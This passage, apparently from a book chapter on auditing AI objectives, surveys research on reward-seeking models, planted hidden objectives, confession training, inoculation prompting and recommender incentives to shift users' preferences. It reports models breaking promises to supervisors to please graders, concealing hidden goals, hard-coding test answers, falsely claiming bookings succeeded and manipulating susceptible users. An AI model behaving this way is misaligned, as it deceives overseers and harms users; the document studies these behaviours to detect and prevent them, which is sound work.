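Suppose an auditor of the CoinRun agent starts out 90 per cent confident that it is pursuing the coin and assigns the other 10 per cent to "go right". Both objectives give every course of action the same score in every training level, so after a thousand levels the auditor's probabilities are unchanged. The auditor then moves the coin, so that the agent must choose between the coin and the right-hand end. If reaching the goal is worth 2 on the scale of R and missing it is worth 0, a run to the right is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under "go right" as under the coin objective. One such run raises the probability of "go right" to 45 per cent, a second to 86 and a third to 98.

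Even the best tests leave some ambiguity. Adding the same amount to the value of every course of action doesn't change the agent's probability of choosing each one, so behaviour cannot reveal it. If the agent always picks the best option, doubling every value makes no difference either, and having no preferences is consistent with any behaviour. The auditor can also find only objectives that are on the list. "Go right" and "go to the tall wall" fit most of the same runs, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. They also found that the part of the agent that chose its moves had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward, so a system may have no single objective that it pursues.

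Another example, from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), is closer to how people train chatbots. If every training label is correct, an agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human would give. Both strategies are optimal in training, but they differ once the human can be fooled. Predicting the human's label is a version of doing whatever the grader will approve, an objective that is a risk in every training process. A developer can move a coin away from the end of a level to distinguish between two goals, but no training example can give a low reward for doing what the grader approves, because that approval determines the reward.

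### Is reward the target?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against an assumption many researchers once took for granted, that a capable agent trained on rewards would end up wanting reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He argues that reward, during training, makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again. If somebody presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot's computations just before the press are about rubbish and bins, so those grow stronger. Thoughts about the button grow stronger only if the robot was already having them and they contributed to its success.

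Turner supposes that the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason not to press it. To avoid the associations of the word "reward", he replaces it with "cognition-updater", applying McDermott's renaming test to reinforcement learning. With the new term, it is no longer obvious why an agent should want its cognition updated.

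Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue food, friends and love. He expects trained agents to care about reward somewhat, but not as their main motive.

One reply, made by gwern according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, is that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward in a plain sense. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly without such planning. The narrower claim still matters because these methods include PPO, which developers have often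 used for chatbots.

The more serious difficulty is that a language model has read about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner's robot had no concept of the button early in training, but a language model can already reason about graders, and training can reinforce that reasoning if it raises scores. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

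### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on real models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They could not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test. Instead they trained the belief in:

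1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, describing a world where OpenAI's automated grader rewards one style of code and some other authority, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped, and trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
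3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used a given style. If the copies side with the grader, the style is more common in the copy that believes the grader likes it.

The second authority is essential. In early trials the documents described only one, and models inferred that others would agree with it. A model that started using the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please users rather than the grader.

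Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it.

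| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 87 per cent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise in this test before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie for reward. It nearly stopped lying once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

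Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained two models to cheat on coding tests, and both also came to favour the grader more. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency elsewhere, for instance in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

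These results count against relying on Turner's argument for language models, but don't refute it. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up on finishing the task and kept its promise, which looks like choosing reward over the task. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which could explain part of the change. The style tests are cleaner, because the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a program works. However, a model may follow the grader for its own sake or as a means to something else, and neither test distinguishes these. Turner was right that an agent does not become a reward-seeker by definition, as the CoinRun agent shows. Whether a given language model has become one has to be tested, and in this run the evidence that it had grew stronger as training went on.

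The evidence on how the tendency grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right one, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four evaluations. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so if it found nothing in a new model, the cause could be a poor set of documents.

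### Planting an objective and looking for it

Nobody knows the true objectives of a commercial chatbot, so an auditor who reports one can't check the answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by planting an objective. They trained a model on synthetic documents about what reward models prefer, and it began to act on those preferences, in effect exploiting the faults of its own reward. They then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of human auditors investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it.

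This showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent. The game is also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again. Other researchers later had AI agents, instead of human teams, audit the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, secretly encouraging emotional attachment and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained each resulting model not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

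The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
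| Text completion, with a second model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing many inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many inputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. Prefilling forces the model's answer to start with words the agent has chosen. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. This technique exposed models that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The models kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

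Five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate only from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did worse on average than ordinary chat.

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Sometimes a tool misled the agent, as when models steered toward honesty admitted to faults they did not have, which they often did, and the agent followed up the false confessions. In other runs the agent saw the right clue but drew no conclusion from it. For example, one model secretly hard-coded the answers to programming tests. A tool that reads internal features returned "competitive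 programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Readers therefore learn little about what an audit could detect when a developer says only that the auditor had access to a certain tool. The agent in these experiments was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might close part of the gap. The experiments also made success easier by allowing ten guesses and using only models with something to find. The success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a model with nothing planted in it.

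### Teaching a model to confess

A simpler approach is to ask the model, provided it can be made to answer honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to teach this honesty with a small amount of training on an unrelated subject. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two conversations, one with a correct answer and one with a false one. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Training on these 770 conversations taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and to admit them when asked.

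They then gave the model objectives in its instructions and told it to keep them secret. In one task, it had to organise a day trip for the user while permanently sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it was a tutor that had to extract the user's email address. After each task, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of confessions that are true. The trained model scored 0.98, and the original model scored 0 because it always denied having a secret. The trained model falsely confessed at most 1 per cent of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the share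 it revealed did not change when Li and colleagues gave it an innocent cover story to tell.

The confessions depended on the model having learned to make the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit errors that somebody else had written into the conversation, it revealed no details in any task. The effect also depended more on what the model believed than on what was true. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers mostly removed the effect, while training it to give the verdict it believed restored much of the effect.

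The limits are substantial. The secret objectives were in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat what it had just read. A model may not be able to put into words an objective it acquired in training, and the CoinRun agent could not have reported its objective at all. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction, and the training made the model more disobedient in general. It followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Li and colleagues think this disobedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. The training also did not stop the model from pursuing its secret objectives, so it is useful only for detection.

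### When the wording changes the model

*Inoculation prompting* is an exception to the pattern so far, in which renaming an objective has made no difference to what an optimiser does. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these ordinarily picks up both habits. The researchers then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. When tested without that sentence, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with a sentence about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish in ordinary type.

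Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the Spanish unsurprising. Training changes a model to the extent that the model fails to predict the examples. A model that has just been told it always speaks Spanish already predicts Spanish, so training barely changes its default behaviour.

The technique also works on more worrying traits. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the malice at test time, while the models still wrote insecure code. To check that the prompt's meaning caused this, Tan and colleagues compared two long, similar prompts about a model that writes code. Only the one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked.

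A milder description can also reduce this malice. Earlier work found that insecure code caused less of it when the training conversations presented the code as educational, and Tan and colleagues argue that the educational framing works in the same way as the harsh one. Both descriptions account for the bad code, so the model can learn to write it without becoming worse in general.

This limits the claim that labels are irrelevant. The name on a dashboard, in a press release or in ranking code doesn't affect what the optimiser computes, although it may influence the staff who use it. But the words in a training prompt are part of the input. McDermott's renaming test distinguishes the two cases. Renaming wellbeing_score to G0034 throughout the ranking code leaves the feed unchanged, while replacing "Spanish" with "G0034" in the training prompt will probably produce a different model. An auditor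 should therefore ask for the training prompts as well as the reward, and treat them as part of the optimiser.

Even here, someone has to measure what the model learned, because a label is not evidence of it. The model told that it was evil came out less malicious, so anyone who judged it by the words in its training prompt would have wrongly expected it to be more malicious.

Tan and colleagues used supervised training on fixed examples in their experiments. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can partly reduce the harm when reinforcement learning rewards cheating, but it can still generalise badly. Choosing the wording of an inoculation prompt is also difficult. Earlier work had found that prompts which bring out a trait more strongly also suppress it better, but in the experiments reported in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to bring out the trait they described,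 possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

The suppressed trait also remains in the model. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it broadly malicious, though that sentence was not used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. This is a correlation in one family of models, but it suggests that an audit using only ordinary prompts could pass a model that misbehaves under unusual ones.

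### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective, investigates, and finds nothing. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the audit would have found an objective that was there. Averaged over the tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. If it never accuses a clean model, a negative result lowers the 20 per cent to 11 in the first case and only to 16 in the second:

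0.2 × 0.487 / (0.2 × 0.487 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

0.2 × 0.778 / (0.2 × 0.778 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

Repeating the audit helps less than it would if runs were independent, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. Sixteen independent attempts at 22.2 per cent each would almost certainly succeed at least once. With ordinary chat, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one type of model it found hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. More runs with the same tool mostly find the easy behaviours again, so the money is usually better spent on a second tool.

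Objectives that arise naturally may be harder to find than any of these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models were trained briefly and narrowly for a single behaviour. Such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas an objective that develops over a long training run may be more spread out. Their agent also knew there was something to look for. In other ways planted objectives are harder to find, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. A natural fault may be easy to see, as when users noticed the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update within days. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, so success rates on planted objectives shouldn't be read as success rates on natural ones.

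A model that follows its grader is especially hard to audit, because an audit is also a kind of grading. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An auditor who tested it in that state would have judged it largely honest, although its honesty depended on a belief that could change.

A negative result therefore shows only that an auditor with certain tools, and a known success rate on certain planted behaviours, searched for a certain time and found no hidden objective. The model may still have one. Developers can make a negative result more informative by planting several behaviours in copies of the model under audit and mixing these with untouched copies. If the auditors find 12 of 20 planted behaviours and wrongly flag one in ten untouched copies, a regulator can use those rates to judge how much weight to give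 a negative result on the original.

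## Testing whether a system gains by changing the people it serves

An auditor can know exactly what a system pursues and still not know whether it does people any good. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to raise users' answers to one monthly question, "How satisfied are you with the help you get?", on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot can raise the score by giving better help, by teaching users to expect less, or by making them so reliant on it that they rate it highly whatever it does. The company can call the objective "wellbeing" in all three cases.

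The score can even rise without any user's answer changing. If 80 users answer 8 and 20 answer 3, the average is 7.0. If half of the dissatisfied users then leave, the average rises to 7.4, although nobody is better off.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls any change that a system causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. This includes changes in what its users like and in who its users are. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. It is a problem when a system scores better because people have changed, and nobody wanted it to score better that way.

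### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows whether a system could gain in this way. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build it from a decision, a reward and any other variables that matter. An arrow means that one variable causally affects another, and an arrow into the decision marks something the system knows when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop. For a recommender whose reward is reported wellbeing, the main arrows are:

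earlier state → recommendation

earlier state → later state

recommendation → later state → reported wellbeing → reward

recommendation → reported wellbeing

"State" covers the user's opinions, tastes, habits and standards. The last line represents the pleasure the user gets from a good recommendation that doesn't change their state.

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X exists if the system's influence on X, taken separately from its other effects, makes a difference to its reward. More formally, let U be the reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward if X took the value that some decision d would give it while everything else stayed as it was. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal way of deciding,

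E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram without numbers is enough to check whether such an incentive is possible. The diagram allows an incentive to control X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Here a path runs from the recommendation through the user's later state to the reward, and renaming "reported wellbeing" does not remove it. The recommender may therefore gain by controlling that state.

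The rule doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so a path counts equally in an app that people open once a year and in one they use all day. It also doesn't separate acceptable paths from unacceptable ones. For example, a chatbot that helps somebody sleep better also raises reported wellbeing by changing the person's later state, which is what it is for. An auditor should therefore split the state into parts, such as how well the person sleeps, what standard they judge their life by and how much they depend on the product. Somebody then has to decide which of these the system may gain by changing.

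Everitt and colleagues also show how a designer could remove a path. They consider a recommender that earns reward for clicks and might use polarising posts to make users click more predictably. The designer could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The recommender then earns nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still earns reward by finding posts the user would like. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would click with their original preferences, excluding the effect of posts they have read since.

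### Short-sighted training and what can undo it

A simpler way to keep a system from gaining by changing its users is to reward only the immediate response. If training counts only today's click, the user's state tomorrow can't affect the reward. Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that this protection can fail without any change to the reward.

The researchers distinguished an incentive that is present from one that is *revealed*, meaning that the training procedure would teach a capable enough learner to act on it. Their tests used tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any revealed incentive. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it half a point now and earns it one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers trained the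 agent to care only about the current round, so it should always defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

They then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those that had cooperated earlier, because they were now collecting the benefit. This happened even when selection took place after every round, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so tends to start the round with an extra point.

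In a second test with the same structure, a program predicted two random numbers. The best prediction for each was zero, but a deliberately wrong guess for one made the other easier to predict later. Ordinary training led the program to predict zero for both, but population-based training often didn't.

Launch decisions can also act as an outer layer of optimisation. If a company trains its feed on immediate clicks but keeps the versions whose users are most active after six months, it may select for changes in people's habits that the ranking model's training doesn't reward.

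Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, though it still reached about 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every round. In a simulated news service, where reading about a topic made users more interested in it, population-based training raised accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Rotation did not work well in this simulation. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that a change of training method increased it while the measure of success stayed the same.

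### A chatbot that treats susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the problem in language models. Their main model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by today's standards. The same model also played the users and rated the replies, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. Repeated rounds of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. There were four settings:

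| Setting | What the simulated users rated well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Replies that followed a pleasant experience of the risky act | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
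| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and mostly behaved well. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. This also happened when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

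This would barely change an average, and a small sample could miss it. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and an auditor tests 50 at random, there is more than a one in three chance that the sample includes no susceptible users. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original. A better test is to hold a conversation twice, changing only what the user's background suggests about their vulnerability, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues made comparisons like this to study the model's written reasoning. The model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so the word "wellbeing" in a model's reasoning is no better evidence than the same word on a company's dashboard.

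Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

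The experiment is better evidence that a model will exploit people than that it will change them. Each therapy conversation was a single reply long, so the simulated users had no time to change, and the model exploited weaknesses they already had. The advice setting is the only one in which a reply influences what the user does next, which then influences a later rating. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful step always enjoyed it. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly.

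They had no real users, and nobody knows how many real people would give such ratings. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 confirmed that training on real thumbs-up data can contribute to flattery, but in its account of the update, OpenAI does not say whether the model flattered vulnerable people more.

In more recent work, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had real people in the United States, Britain and India talk to a model about public policy, finance and health, extending tests first released with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how far it changed participants' beliefs and decisions, some of which had real stakes. An auditor needs both measurements, since a model may try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds with good arguments. These experiments cover only how a finished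 model behaves in conversation, so an auditor would still need to test what the model would learn from further training on those people's ratings.

### Rewarding only the effects that bypass the person

Even if a reward must depend on the user's state, a designer can ensure that the system earns nothing by changing that state. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call *delicate* state, meaning variables, such as political beliefs, for which a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variable.

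Z is the delicate variable, Z_a is the value it takes after action a, and Z₀ is the value it would have taken after some default action. An ordinary system picks the action with the highest U(a, Z_a), while a path-specific system picks the action with the highest U(a, Z₀), as if Z had developed as it would have by default.

In an invented example, users give a chatbot a rating equal to the help they received plus their dependence on it, because dependent users rate everything higher. Their dependence would be 1 by default.

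| Reply | Help | Later dependence | Rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Teaches the user to solve it | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Encourages reliance | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

A chatbot trained on ratings learns to encourage reliance. If the calculation holds people's dependence fixed at 1, the chatbot no longer gains from making them dependent. The reply that encourages reliance then scores worst, and the reply that solves the problem scores best.

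But solving the problem for people still raises their dependence from 1 to 2 as a side effect. The path-specific score leaves out this rise, and it also leaves out the drop in dependence from the teaching reply. To prevent the rise, a designer would have to limit dependence itself.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with users' preferences as the delicate variable. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Some drift occurred even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw.

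The method also depends on getting the causal model right. Suppose the company can't observe help directly and estimates it by subtracting the default dependence of 1 from each rating. This estimate counts any extra dependence as help. The reply that encourages reliance then appears to give 8 points of help, more than the 7 for solving the problem, so the path-specific objective chooses it again. A missing arrow in the causal model would cause the same error. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' loyalty as fair to influence, which is reasonable if people are loyal because the service is good but not if they are loyal because they can't stop using it.

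Experiments alone can't determine the right model. Beyond a single step, even plentiful experimental data generally can't identify the effect along one causal path without further assumptions. Designers can calculate that effect in a simulator, but the result then depends on how they model the simulated people.

### Estimating the shift before release

A developer can also leave the incentive in place and penalise the changes a system causes in users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that standard engagement measures don't account for these changes. A recommender that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged.

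They first train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender. They then judge the recommended items by three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random recommender. The difference between the first set and the other two measures the *induced preference shift*.

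They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions, which made them easier to engage. The figures are total engagement by each standard:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
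| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender's recommendations had slightly negative value by the preferences its users started with, yet anyone who looked only at the first column would release it. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, but by less. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but engagement measured by current preferences fell by about 30 per cent, a drop few companies would accept unless forced to.

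These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company can't observe. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the same quantities from behaviour, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised recommender's estimated score by initial preferences was 1.28, when the true value was −0.08, so a rule requiring a score above zero would have wrongly passed it. The method is therefore safer for comparing two recommenders than for deciding whether one is acceptable. The study also doesn't show that the method would work on real people, whose preferences change in more complicated ways.

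### Advice changes people too

Teachers, doctors and friends all change what people believe and want, and a chatbot that never did so would be useless. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, since people form preferences partly by interacting with their surroundings. On this view, a rule against changing users would forbid every good explanation, because explanations change what people believe.

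The objection defeats a rule against all change, but incentive tests check whether a system gains by changing people. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A system with no incentive to change preferences can still give someone an argument that changes their mind, but it gains nothing extra from the change.

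Some systems, though, are meant to gain by changing people. A clinic that earns a bonus for each patient who gives up smoking gains by changing what its patients want, and few would object. The patients came for that change, and the bonus depends on something that is good for them by their own account. A chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings gains when its users expect less, whether or not that is good for anyone. So an auditor who finds an incentive to change people also has to ask whether the system would gain just as much from a version of the change that the person would object to.

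### Compared with what?

Every claim that a system has changed people needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that after a year of using a companion chatbot, people spend 7 hours a week with friends.

| Comparison | Hours with friends | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The same people a year earlier | 10 | −3 |
| A similar group with no chatbot | 8 | −1 |
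| A similar group with the chatbot before training on user ratings | 6 | +1 |

All three figures could be correct. The first includes everything that happened to these people in a year, the second measures only the effect of the product, and the third measures only the effect of training on ratings. A company accused of isolating its users could truthfully cite the third.

*Earlier preferences* are the easiest baseline to record. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude, because people change for good reasons and a system that followed it strictly would try to keep them as they were. It suits short periods, when little would have changed anyway. It is weaker for someone who has used the product for years, because earlier versions of the product may have shaped the preferences it treats as the person's own.

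*A random policy* removes the optimiser's choices but leaves the product in place. For a feed, Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how preferences would develop naturally. But a random feed also changes people, as Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed. A chatbot that produced random text would not be a useful comparison, so the nearest equivalent is the model before the training being tested.

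Comparing against *no system* is the natural way to judge a whole product, and researchers have done this with real people. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing. Such a study can miss effects that a product has on everyone at once, because people who stop using it still live among its users.

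This baseline is too cautious as a strict rule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a good outcome when a system can influence what people want, and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. Under one criterion, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always meets this criterion, and Kanwal and Tran object that in practice the criterion would often recommend doing nothing.

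Kanwal and Tran would rather ask what people *endorse on reflection*. They would allow a policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with how things went, judged by their final preferences, stays below a set limit. This allows for education and recovery from addiction, which people often resist at first and are glad of later. The weakness is that the system has influenced the preferences used to judge it. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into needing it may sincerely approve of the result, and more complete manipulation is more likely to pass the test. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including limits on manipulation, but their paper is a theoretical sketch and they have not tested the proposal.

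An auditor can partly correct for this by describing the change to similar people who never used the system and asking whether they would want it. If users approve and the others are appalled, manipulation is one explanation. Another is that the users learned something, as people who have come to love opera hear it differently from people who haven't. To tell which, the auditor has to look at how the change came about, including what the system told users and what it left out.

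## Choosing a measure of wellbeing to optimise, or declining to

A company that wants its system to do people good needs a number that goes up when they are better off, and needs it often enough to train a model or choose between two versions of a product. Five kinds of measure are available, and the ones closest to wellbeing yield the least data.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can rise without anyone being better off | How much data |
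|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether people choose to come back | Habit, dependence, notifications, flattery | Every user, every day |
| Item-level survey | What people think of one post or reply | A convenient choice of question, or items that only sound worthwhile | A small random sample, extended by prediction |
| User-level survey | How people feel about the product or their lives | Lower expectations, or unhappy users leaving | Thousands of answers, weeks or months apart |
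| Expert rubric | Qualities that raters were told to look for | Items that imitate those qualities | Every item, once a classifier has learned the rubric |
| Outcome outside the product | Symptoms, sleep, time with friends | Healthier people joining or staying | Hundreds or thousands of people in a trial |

According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more of it. Retention does reflect people's choices. Several platforms told the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper that they had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users came back less. People evidently prefer the ranked feed in the sense that they return to it more, but this doesn't show whether it is good for them.

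An item-level survey asks about a single post, for example whether it was worth the user's time. Because the platform picks respondents at random, a few very active users can't dominate the answers as they dominate likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use in recommendation as far from pervasive. The wording matters a great deal. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, they mostly choose 4 or 5. A company can try out questions until one supports a decision it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but the survey was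 then not independent evidence that those measures were right.

Since few people answer surveys, platforms train models to predict the answers. The correlation between predicted and real answers is about 0.2, as mentioned earlier. If the relation is linear, a post whose predicted answer is two standard deviations above average will get real answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

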